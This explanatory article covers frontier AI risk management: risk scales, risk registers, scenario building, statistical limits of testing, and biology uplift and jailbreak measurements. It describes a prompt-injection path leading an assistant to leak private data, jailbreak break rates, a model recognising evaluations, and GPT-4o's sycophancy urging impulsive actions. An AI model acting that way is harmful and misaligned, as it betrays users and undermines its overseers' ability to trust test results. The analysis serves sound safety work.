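# Risk scales in AI safety: identifying, measuring and deciding whether to accept risks that cannot be fully tested

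## What a risk scale is, and why finding a risk is separate from accepting it

A risk scale is an ordered set of risk levels with a rule for assigning a system to one of them. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and systems of the day) use risk scales to decide whether to release a model and what protections it needs first. Nuclear and aviation regulators did something similar decades earlier. AI risk is harder to assess because a model with millions of users is used in far more situations than any test can cover. People still have to estimate the risk and then decide whether to accept it.

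Suppose a company has a new model ready, and one of the last tests concerns dangerous biology. Volunteers with no laboratory training attempt ten steps of growing a virus, using a harmless stand-in. On average, they get four steps right with a search engine and six with the model. The head of the company wants to know how risky the model is and whether the company can release it on Friday.

A biologist with enough data could say how risky a model is but would have no special authority on whether to release it. That decision also depends on what else the model is good for and how much danger the people who might get hurt are willing to accept.

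### From a test result to a level

A *hazard* is a possible source of *harm*. Here the hazard is the model's ability to help someone grow a pathogen, and the harm would be people falling ill and dying. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be, *likelihood* is how probable it is over a stated period, and *risk* is the combination of the two. (Risk managers, unlike statisticians, use "likelihood" and "probability" interchangeably.) A *safeguard* is anything that lowers the likelihood or the severity, such as a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses. The *inherent risk* is the risk before any safeguards. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains once they are working, and a release decision is about this remaining risk.

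By these definitions, the volunteers' two extra steps are evidence of a hazard, but they aren't enough to estimate a risk. For that, the company would also need a rough idea of how many people would try such a thing, how many of them would manage the parts the model can't help with, how often the filter would stop them, and how many people an outbreak would kill.

The word "risk" has more than one official meaning. ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for managing risk in any organisation, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which ISO publishes with its electrical counterpart to advise people who write safety standards, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a survey of what remains unsettled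 at each stage of risk management, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give Guide 51 priority on content because they are concerned with protecting human life. Its narrower meaning is also the useful one for the company with the virus test.

Likelihood and severity are separate quantities, so knowing both doesn't always settle which of two risks is worse. In *The Concepts of Efficacy and Safety*, the US Office of Technology Assessment (1978) thought that a small chance of death could be worse than a large chance of pain. A risk scale settles such comparisons in advance by assigning different kinds of risk to a shared set of levels. Ziosi and colleagues cite a simple scale from British nuclear regulation, in which a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is "unacceptable" and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". The two cut-offs create three levels, and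 once somebody has estimated a plant's risk, comparing it with the cut-offs gives the plant's level.

But the names of those levels are judgments about whether to accept the risk. "Between one in a million and one in ten thousand" describes the risk from a plant, while "unacceptable" implies what its operator should do about it. Scales that use words instead of numbers make it even easier to confuse the two. If a company rates its model "low risk", a reader can't tell whether the risk is small or small enough to accept, and the person who chose the label may not have noticed the difference.

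The definition of "safe" has the same problem. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), a paper on defence systems, explains that Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) collects definitions from the engineering literature, one of which describes tolerable risk as risk judged "acceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Laboratory instruments can't measure whether a risk meets that standard. Ordinary speakers often mean something stricter by "safe". *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), which covers rules for automated driving, contrasts the engineers' usage with the Cambridge Dictionary, where being safe means not being in danger or at risk at all. So when a company calls its model safe, meaning that the remaining risk is low enough, its customers may think there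 is no risk.

### The five stages

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages. They take the overall structure from ISO 31000 and much of the safety content from Guide 51, and they note that the stages vary from one standard to the next. For the company with the virus test, the stages look like this:

1. **Planning.** The company describes the system, its users and its purpose. It also sets its criteria, including how much risk it will accept and how it will measure that risk.
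2. **Identification.** It lists the sources of harm, the events that could follow from them, the existing controls and the consequences. Help with growing a virus is one entry on what should be a long list.
3. **Analysis.** It gathers information and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The volunteer test belongs here.
4. **Evaluation.** It compares the estimate with the criteria from the planning stage and decides whether to accept the risk or reduce it.
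5. **Mitigation.** It adds safeguards until the residual risk is acceptable.

In the five-stage scheme, "evaluation" means deciding whether to accept a risk, but AI companies usually use the word for a test of a model, which a risk manager would class as analysis.

Measurement takes place during identification and analysis. It ends when the company has an estimate, with its uncertainty attached, and the decision begins when someone compares that estimate with a limit. The company chooses that limit earlier, at the planning stage, before measuring anything. This order matters because a company that tests first and picks its limit afterwards can always set the limit just above the result. If the volunteers got six steps out of ten and nobody wrote down a limit beforehand, there is a fair chance that Friday's meeting will set the limit at seven.

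Mitigation involves both analysis and decisions. Building a filter is engineering, choosing to pay for it is a decision, and finding out how much it helps takes more analysis. Ziosi and colleagues define mitigation more narrowly than general risk managers would. They exclude simply accepting the risk, as well as measures such as insurance, which transfers the company's loss to somebody else but does nothing for the people who fall ill.

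Their survey sorts each open problem into one of three types: a lack of scientific or technical consensus, a poor fit with established risk management, or a failure to carry out what people already agree on. Of the ten problems listed for the planning stage, where a company decides how much risk it will take, five are of the poor-fit type and five are failures of implementation. The sorting is a judgement call, and one could argue with particular entries, but on their reading, missing science is not holding up this stage.

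### Where the separation comes from

The distinction between measuring a risk and accepting it is older than modern AI. Its best-known early statement is William Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), a book on product and workplace safety that came out of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. The book has separate chapters on "Measuring risk" and "Judging safety". Measuring risk is the empirical work of estimating how probable and how bad a harm is, while judging safety is normative, meaning that it concerns what people ought to put up with. In *Public safety*, an editorial about the book in the magazine *Physics Today*, Harold Davis (1976) argued that scientists and engineers can only estimate risk, not evaluate safety, and that the public or its representatives must then decide whether the risk is acceptable.

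On this account, the mistake to prevent was treating an expert's judgment that something is safe as a scientific finding. Davis complained that some scientists had begun plainly advocating in public, and that newspapers were publishing verdicts on nuclear power almost daily, although nobody had a complete comparison of its risks and benefits with those of coal. But according to Davis, one of the study's main conclusions was that scientists should get more involved, and explain to policymakers and the public what a safety determination means and what its limits are.

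Lowrance still drew this distinction a decade later. In 1987 the journal *Science* ran a group of articles on health risks. In *Taking Chances on Risk Assessment*, Lowrance agreed with much of the article by Richard Wilson and E.A.C. Crouch but regretted that it did not clearly separate the scientific functions from the social ones.

Acceptability can't be part of the risk estimate itself, because the same risk can be acceptable in one situation and unacceptable in another. The Office of Technology Assessment, which defined safety as a judgement of the acceptability of risk in a specified situation, used the example of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Radiotherapy and chemotherapy for it can cause a second cancer. Patients may well accept that risk because the treatment very often gives them a normal life span, but nobody would accept a headache pill that carried the same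 probability of an equally severe cancer.

The other founding text came from government. By the early 1980s, US agencies had been through bruising disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances, and Congress asked for a study of how they assessed risks. The result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. In it, *risk assessment* is the use of facts to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard. *Risk management* is the weighing of policy options and the choice among them, with economic and political concerns included. (This is narrower than the ISO usage, in which risk management is the whole process, measurement and all.)

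The Red Book committee divided assessment into four steps. An assessor asks whether a chemical causes an illness, then how the chance of illness changes with the dose, then how much of the chemical people are exposed to, and finally combines the answers into a description of the risk and its uncertainty. At many points the data are insufficient, and the assessor has to choose between defensible ways of filling the gap. One of the committee's examples concerns a nitrosamine, a cancer-causing compound. Three standard mathematical models gave estimates of 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion for the dose that would cause cancer in one rat in a million, so the highest estimate was ninety times the lowest.

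The committee worried that agency officials could use a gap like that to support the decision they wanted, choosing cautious assumptions if they wanted to regulate a substance and relaxed ones if they didn't. Either way, the choice would look like science to the public. The committee argued that once people see this happening, the assessment loses credibility and the decision based on it may lose legitimacy. Even the appearance of influence can have this effect.

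Davis's account of Lowrance focuses on the danger that experts, through their measurements, will end up making a decision that belongs to the public. The Red Book focuses more on the danger that decision-makers' wishes will influence the measurements. Both could happen at the company with the virus test. Its scientists might write "low risk" and so settle the release without anyone having discussed it. Or its managers, with a launch date in mind, might press the scientists to assume that few people would ever try to grow a virus.

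The committee rejected proposals from an industry group and a bill in Congress that would, roughly, have put assessors and deciders in separate organisations. Its survey of agencies found no clear evidence that the influence it feared depended on how separate the staffs were. It also thought the two groups need to talk, because assessors can't estimate a rule's effect without knowing which rules are under consideration, and deciders need to hear from assessors how uncertain the numbers are. The committee instead asked for a clear *conceptual* distinction, backed by written assessments that mark what is science and what is policy, independent scientific review, and guidelines that fix the gap-filling assumptions in advance. It never claimed that an assessment could be wholly free of policy, and later critics of the separation have built on that admission. The approach has nevertheless lasted,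 and the US Environmental Protection Agency reports in *The History of Risk at EPA* that it has worked the book's principles into its practices to this day.

### Why AI strains the scheme

Planning starts with a statement of what the product is for. For a sleeping pill that statement is short, but it can still mislead. Thalidomide went on sale as a safe sleeping pill after tests found no major ill effects, but nobody had tested what it did to a fetus. A general-purpose model has no comparably short statement of use. People use it to write wedding speeches and debug payroll software, and a few will ask it about viruses. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list how people might misuse their systems. Other firms also retrain these models and build them into their own products, so it is often unclear which firm should list a given misuse.

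AI also changes quickly, which causes problems for a process that sets its criteria at the start. After setting limits for one model, a company may update it, connect it to new tools or replace it. Many developers respond by estimating *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds compared with a baseline, which is often their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model is only slightly riskier than the last and so can pass the comparison, while the total risk climbs.

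The worst harms on an AI company's list are also hard to assess because there are almost no past cases to count. Aviation engineers have decades of flight records. The Red Book committee thought the basic problem with chemicals was sparse and uncertain knowledge, which no reorganisation would cure, but toxicologists could at least test chemicals on rats. For the worst AI harms, companies have to estimate likelihood by reasoning about each step that leads to the harm, using tests and expert judgement where they can.

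Most frontier developers therefore use *capability thresholds*, which are limits on what a model can do, as a stand-in for limits on likelihood and severity, because capabilities are easier to observe. An example is "No release above seven steps out of ten". A developer could quickly check whether a model meets this limit, but it still wouldn't know how many people would attempt those steps.

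## Listing the risks

Assessors can only estimate the risks they have thought to list. The company with the virus test ran it because somebody had already listed biological weapons as a risk. Otherwise, nobody would have recruited the volunteers, and Friday's meeting would have had no result to discuss.

Risk managers list risks in a *risk register*. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a register should also record the assumptions behind the list, the methods that produced it and the changes between versions. Engineers have filled in registers for decades, using methods such as the hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a chemical plant with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less". The team might ask what would happen if a pipe carried no coolant, or too much. This method suits a plant because engineers have drawings of it and know what each pipe is for.

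Nobody has a drawing like that for a general-purpose AI model. Assessors can instead start from dangers that experts already agree on, trace paths between the system's properties and possible harms, or ask skilled people to explore the model with no particular danger in mind. These approaches tend to miss different risks, so a careful assessor would use all three.

### Starting from agreed domains

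Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document that names the severe risks the company watches for and the point at which it will add protections or hold a model back. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the big developers that belong to this industry body choose those risks. It gives four features that make a risk suitable for a framework:

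- **Heightened marginal risk.** The model adds danger beyond what people could already do with existing tools, such as search engines.
- **Severity and scale.** The harm could reach many people or cost tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility.** There is a believable path to extreme harm, even if it is unlikely.
- **Velocity and irreversibility.** The harm could arrive too fast for anyone to respond, or be permanent.

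The Forum sees agreement forming around three domains that fit: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour, which includes AI systems that act against their developers' intentions or speed up AI research beyond what people can oversee.

An assessor who starts from one of these domains consults specialists and then narrows the domain to a specific threat. "Chemical weapons" might become "people with little training making a known chemical weapon", and then a list of the tasks those people would need help with. Workshops, role-played exercises and the history of similar technologies all help the assessor do this. The main advantage of starting from a domain is that biosecurity and computer security experts have long studied these dangers, so the assessor can build on their work.

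But each criterion also excludes some risks. If a chatbot makes millions of people slightly worse at judging evidence, the harm builds up slowly and doesn't meet the criterion of speed. Biased advice to employers could hurt a great many applicants without looking like a catastrophe. A danger fails on credibility if nobody has worked out how it would lead to harm, which is likely to be the case at first for a really new danger. The Forum points out that many developers have broader policies for other risks. Still, the framework is where a company commits to stopping, so a risk outside it may have no agreed point at which anyone would delay a release.

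OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has similar criteria but adds that the company must be able to measure the relevant capability. This is an odd requirement, because a risk doesn't get smaller when nobody can test for it. The company moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list, of areas it researches but does not yet track as closely, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to secrets. It also dropped persuasion, saying that the risks fell outside its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed solutions from society at large. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework split AI safety experts, with some praising its clearer risk categories and others voicing concerns.

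The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, by contrast, commits its signatories to assess four named risks, including harmful manipulation. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet European and Californian rules, so that framework covers manipulation.

| List | What counts as severe | Manipulation | Loss of control |
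|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's agreed domains | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars | Absent | Included, as autonomous behaviour |
| OpenAI's own framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Dropped in 2025 | Self-improvement tracked, other parts under research |
| European Commission's named risks | Significant impact on the EU market | Included | Included |
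| OpenAI's framework for regulators | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | Included, approach "exploratory" | Included |

So OpenAI has two lists, and the number of deaths that counts as severe is far lower on one than on the other. OpenAI explains that its own framework deals with the most serious risks and may define them differently. That is reasonable, but it means readers can't tell whether manipulation is a serious risk by checking whether it is on a list.

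### Tracing paths through the system

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the system itself. Their model is the method that nuclear engineers use to trace the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core. Engineers can break a power station into pumps and valves with known failure rates, but nobody can do this with a neural network. The paper therefore divides the problem into four kinds of "aspect":

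- **Capabilities**, such as planning or writing code.
- **Domain knowledge**, such as biochemistry.
- **Affordances**, meaning what the system has access to and how people have set it up, such as an open internet connection.
- **Impact domains**, meaning the people, institutions and ecosystems that could suffer.

The assessor takes one aspect at a time, imagines it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, holds everything else fixed, and asks what new harm becomes possible. The paper calls this bottleneck analysis.

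Next, the assessor asks whether harm could come from the system's competence, as when it writes a convincing fraudulent email, or from its incompetence, as when it misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong files. Harm can also come from both together. For example, a system that plans well but misunderstands a safety rule may carry out a dangerous plan efficiently. Finally, the assessor looks at combinations of aspects. Logical reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network might together allow an attack that would be impossible without all three.

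The assessor then connects the aspects into paths. In *forward chaining*, the assessor starts with a property of the system and works out, step by step, what could follow until somebody gets hurt. *Backward chaining* means starting with the injury and working back through what must have happened before it, one step at a time. The Forum also recommends combining the two directions.

A full path in this method has six parts, all shown in one of the paper's examples. An assistant can add outside documents to its store of reference material (the source aspect), so an attacker could plant a document containing hidden instructions (the first hazard). The assistant adds the document to its store (an intermediate step). Later, while answering a routine question, it retrieves the instructions and acts on them (the mechanism that carries the harm onward). It sends people's private data to the attacker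 (the final hazard), and those people lose their privacy (the impact).

An assessor who looked only at the model's knowledge would probably miss this path, because the path depends on what the model can read and where it can send things. Ziosi and colleagues find this gap in many companies' frameworks, which cover capabilities closely but cover affordances and the setting in which people use the system much less.

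There is little evidence so far that the method finds more real risks. Wisakanto and colleagues report that expert reviewers liked it, but the tool was a spreadsheet in early user testing, and the team left for later any studies of how well it covers the hazards. They also accept that no one can list every way AI could cause harm, and they tell assessors to add to the sample hazards provided. Without that warning, assessors could mistake a long, tidy taxonomy for a complete one.

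### Exploring without a target

In *red teaming*, people try to make a system misbehave. They usually look for a known kind of misbehaviour, such as a chatbot producing hateful text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes this from open-ended red teaming, in which the testers choose what to look for and may find a risk nobody had named. They might also find a new route to a familiar harm. The paper's example is a model that can take in much longer texts than its predecessor and so performs better on tasks it has not seen before, which could change the risk in a domain the company thought it understood.

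To search properly for unknown risks, a company would recruit people from several fields, give them time to explore the model without a checklist, and ask them to write up anything that could do serious damage. Assessors would then work out how each finding could lead to harm and decide whether it belonged in the register. Developers rarely commit to anything so thorough, and the same paper gave one framework 7% for its search for unknown risks. The European chapter requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but as part of analysing risks the company has already identified.

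Exploration can add to a list but can't show that the list is complete. Wisakanto and colleagues note that testers often can't tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. According to the Forum, new entries can also come from watching how people use a model after release and from asking experts in fields outside the current domains. Databases of past AI incidents help too, although Ziosi and colleagues caution that many rely on voluntary reports and may overrepresent incidents that caught the public's attention.

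### From an ability to a scenario

"Cyberattack" is a good entry in a risk register, but an assessor can't estimate how likely it is until they specify who attacks whom, what the model contributes and what happens next.

Suppose the *ability* is finding known flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. The *user* is a gang of extortionists with no skilled programmer. (A foreign intelligence agency might be more dangerous, but it already employs people who can do this, so the model would add less.) The *target* is a group of hospitals with old software. The *harm* is that the hospitals lose access to patient records, send ambulances elsewhere and postpone operations, and some patients die.

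Working backward from the deaths shows that the backups would have to fail too, and the staff would have to be unable to manage on paper. This method also reveals a path that doesn't involve a gang, in which the hospitals' own AI assistant has permission to manage the records and wipes them by mistake. That path needs a separate scenario because a filter that blocks malicious requests would not prevent it.

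The assessor can now write the gang's scenario in one sentence. Within a year of the model's release, at least one group of five or fewer people, who could not have managed the attack with 2021 tools, uses the model to lock a hospital group serving a million patients out of its records for a week, and more than 50 people die as a result. OpenAI uses 2021 as its baseline for existing tools. Two assessors who read this scenario will at least be estimating the same thing. They can also split it into smaller questions, such as how many gangs would try and how often the backups would fail, and look for evidence on each before estimating the probability of the whole scenario.

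Every added detail makes a scenario less likely. An assessor who rates only the hospital attack leaves out attacks on banks, water companies and all other targets, so the likelihood of that one scenario is much too low an estimate for "cyberattack" as a whole. Under the European chapter, a company should develop an appropriate number of scenarios for each risk, but the company decides what number is appropriate.

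The list of risks also depends on how severe harm is defined. If 60 patients died, the attack would count as severe under the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators but fall far below the threshold in OpenAI's own framework. Both documents cover cyberattacks because larger ones are possible, but an assessor using the higher threshold could reasonably leave this scenario out.

### What happens to a missing risk

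Wisakanto and colleagues built a spreadsheet tool that assigns a system the highest risk level among the scenarios assessors have rated. A scenario that nobody listed can't raise that level, so omitting it has the same effect as setting its likelihood to zero. No assessor would defend an estimate of zero, but they don't have to because it is never written down.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that staff had been discussing the risks of sycophancy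 for a while, but had not explicitly flagged it for hands-on testing and had no specific evaluation for it before release.

So people at the company knew about the risk, and it still wasn't on the list that mattered. OpenAI had published its revised framework ten days before the update, but flattery would hardly have qualified for it, since the framework covers only risks that could cause at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries. This is a problem for the Forum's argument that other policies deal with the lesser risks, because those policies can only do so if somebody has listed the risks there too.

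Asking staff what worries them is an easy way to find risks of this kind, but it won't reveal dangers that nobody has imagined. To allow for those, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest leaving a generous buffer in the overall estimate. An assessor could add a line for "everything else", though it is hard to see how to choose the figure.

Leaving a risk off the list has much the same practical effect as accepting it, except that nobody has weighed the risk against the model's benefits or taken responsibility for the decision. A company makes value judgements before its scientists have measured anything, when it decides how many deaths count as severe or whether damage to an election counts at all.

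### The case for a short list

A longer list would miss fewer risks, but it would also take longer to test. The European chapter treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. At that rate, one team testing 15 risks in turn would need at least 300 working days, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then. The company could hire more teams, but they would need specialists in each field, and few people know both virology and language models. A company that spread its budget over 50 risks might have given the volunteers a short questionnaire instead of a laboratory exercise, and missed that they got two more steps right with the model. OpenAI similarly justifies its high bar by saying that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size.

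Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth anyway, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is persuasive for a first pass, when the assessor doesn't yet know which questions are right, but less so for a release decision that depends on whether a model gives real help with a weapon, because a mediocre answer could be badly wrong.

A company can keep a long register of risks, which takes little work, and choose a few of them for testing, which takes much more. The European process works roughly this way. Companies first consider a wide range of risks, including those to mental health, democratic processes and the environment, and then narrow them down, though the four named risks always stay on the list. Narrowing the list is safer if, for each risk it doesn't test, the company writes down why and what would change its mind. OpenAI published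 its reasons for dropping persuasion, so outsiders could at least dispute them.

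## What a limited set of tests can show

In the hospital example, an AI assistant accidentally wipes records that it has permission to manage. Suppose testers give the assistant 10,000 routine tasks before release, and it never wipes anything it should have kept. That is encouraging, but an assistant that wrongly wiped records once in every 5,000 tasks, on average, would still have about a one in seven chance of completing the same test without a mistake.

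### The rule of three

Statisticians have a quick way to find the worst failure rate that could plausibly lie behind a clean test. Let p be the chance of failure on each trial and n the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. So after n trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is why statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The "95%" means that if the true rate were any higher, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. (It doesn't quite mean that there is a 95% chance of the rate being below the bound, although a statistician who began by treating every rate as equally likely would get almost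 the same figure.)

For the hospital assistant, the test puts an upper bound of 3/10,000, or 0.03%, on the failure rate. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day, though the true number could be as low as zero.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Most failures at 100 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 a day |
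| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every ten days |

A single failure during the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Fixing that failure does not restore the 3/n bound, because the repaired model is a new system that has not passed any trials.

How much this matters depends on the failure. Producing 30,000 clumsy sentences a day wouldn't justify delaying a release, but wiping 30,000 patient records would be a disaster. For the worst harms on a company's list, even one failure may be too many, and ordinary tests are far too small to rule one out. Typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), while models in use process billions a day.

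### Testing for one failure in a billion

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. Regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this for one flight computer would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand computers at once would still take about 340 years.

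In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA worked through such cases in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and concluded that nobody could establish these rates by statistical testing. One proposed solution was to have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions and use the majority's output. If the versions failed independently, they would almost never all fail at once. But engineers would first have to show that the teams hadn't made the same mistakes, and they couldn't show that by testing either.

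Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that someone who has watched a system run for a while without failing, and has no other evidence, should give roughly even odds on its running for that long again. At 100 million uses a day, 10,000 uses take less than nine seconds, so a system that passes 10,000 test tasks without failing has about even odds of getting through the first nine seconds after release. Littlewood and Strigini also judged that other evidence, such as how carefully the developers had worked, was far from enough to support a claim of one in a billion.

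The arithmetic depends only on the number of trials, so these results apply to trained AI models as well as to hand-written software. AI companies can easily run thousands of copies of a model at once, but Jones and colleagues thought that simulating millions to billions of queries would be prohibitively expensive. Somebody would also have to check the answers. If an automatic checker catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

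AI is harder to test in other ways. Aircraft engineers can review their code and then leave it unchanged for years, but a model's behaviour can shift after launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts that the biosecurity group now runs on models regularly. Most models gave steady results that autumn, but in early November 2026 the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%. Strictly, the count of trials without a failure has to restart from zero after any change like that.

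### When real use differs from the test

The rule of three works only if the trials are a random sample of real use, which they rarely are for a general-purpose model. Testers tend to write clear requests in good English, while users misspell things, switch languages and paste in long documents. A company can sample from a small early release, but Jones and colleagues note that this doesn't account for changes over time, and people will find new uses for a model once it can do more.

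The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the testers made their 10,000 tasks by rewording 1,000 tasks ten times each. If the assistant treats every version of a task the same way, the testers have effectively run 1,000 trials, and the bound is 0.3% instead of 0.03%.

Attackers cause a bigger problem because they search for failures. If one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards, ordinary users will hardly ever type it, but an attacker who finds it can post it online for thousands to use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, employs experts to search in this way. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement of its findings, reported that the experts found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested, and that the time they needed to find a general way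 round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

The effort needed to break a model is a more useful measure of its security against attackers than a failure rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of getting four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken. Results like these can't be turned into failure rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding one failure from estimating its probability, and a search may well find a prompt so strange that no ordinary user would write it.

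Tests of ability can also underestimate what a model can do. A model that fails a task with a simple prompt may succeed with better instructions, extra tools or some retraining. Testers may have a few weeks to try these methods, while attackers have months. This is one reason for a company to keep a safety margin between a model's test score and the limit the company has set.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports one alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose the hospital assistant suspected a test in 9,600 of its 10,000 clean trials. If it behaves differently when it suspects a test, only the other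 400 trials are good evidence about ordinary use, and the bound rises to 0.75%.

If the assistant behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, all 10,000 trials still count. So the company needs to know how much suspicion changes behaviour, as well as how often it occurs. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that Anthropic had reported little about the size of this effect for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. But it gave little or no estimate of whether the model had behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

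### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a real and much larger version of the company's volunteer test. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants received training in safety and in how to use AI models, but otherwise had to work things out for themselves. The people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

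The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on some other measures. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

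The trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help novices. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It is better evidence against very large effects, at least for those models and those users.

AI appears to help novices more on written tests than in the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems rose from about 5% to over 17% when they had AI. A company that relied on such problems alone could easily overestimate how much its model would help someone in a laboratory. The laboratory trial could underestimate this help, because more practised users might have got more out of the models. Both groups rated YouTube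 as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, and models have improved a great deal since summer 2025.

As with the company's own volunteer test, even a perfect result wouldn't give the probability of an attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, paid people to attend, and tested the tasks separately rather than as a whole project. The risk added by a given ratio also depends on the attacker's initial chance of success. Making success 1.4 times as likely adds 0.4 in a million if that chance is one in a million, but 10,000 times as much if it is one in a hundred.

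### How often attacks get past safeguards

The people in the laboratory trial used models without filters, so the trial did not test safeguards. The security company Gray Swan measures safeguards in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that one attempt to get help with a biological weapon will succeed. In November 2026, this was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4%, 2.3% and 5.7%.

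Gray Swan also runs public contests to break models. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant.

Even a low success rate, such as 2.9%, matters because an attacker can try again. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts and a 95% chance after about 100. In general, it takes about 3/p attempts to reach a 95% chance, where p is the success rate per attempt. This is the rule of three in reverse. At a rate of 0.3%, it would take about 1,000 attempts.

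Real attempts are not independent, though. Only about a quarter of the people in the contest broke any model, so the average is too high for most of them and too low for the best. The contest also counted every message as an attempt, so someone who breaks a model through a long conversation lowers the break rate despite succeeding. These figures are good for comparing models that faced the same people in the same contest, but it would be a mistake to apply the 2.8% figure to another group of attackers.

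A break rate is not a probability of harm, which also depends on the number of attacks. A break means that the model answered a request it should have refused, but the answer may be wrong, or the attacker may be unable to use it. The company may also notice 100 suspicious messages and close the account. Estimating the likelihood of harm from a break rate or a laboratory result requires a *risk model*, a step-by-step account of how a hazard leads to harm.

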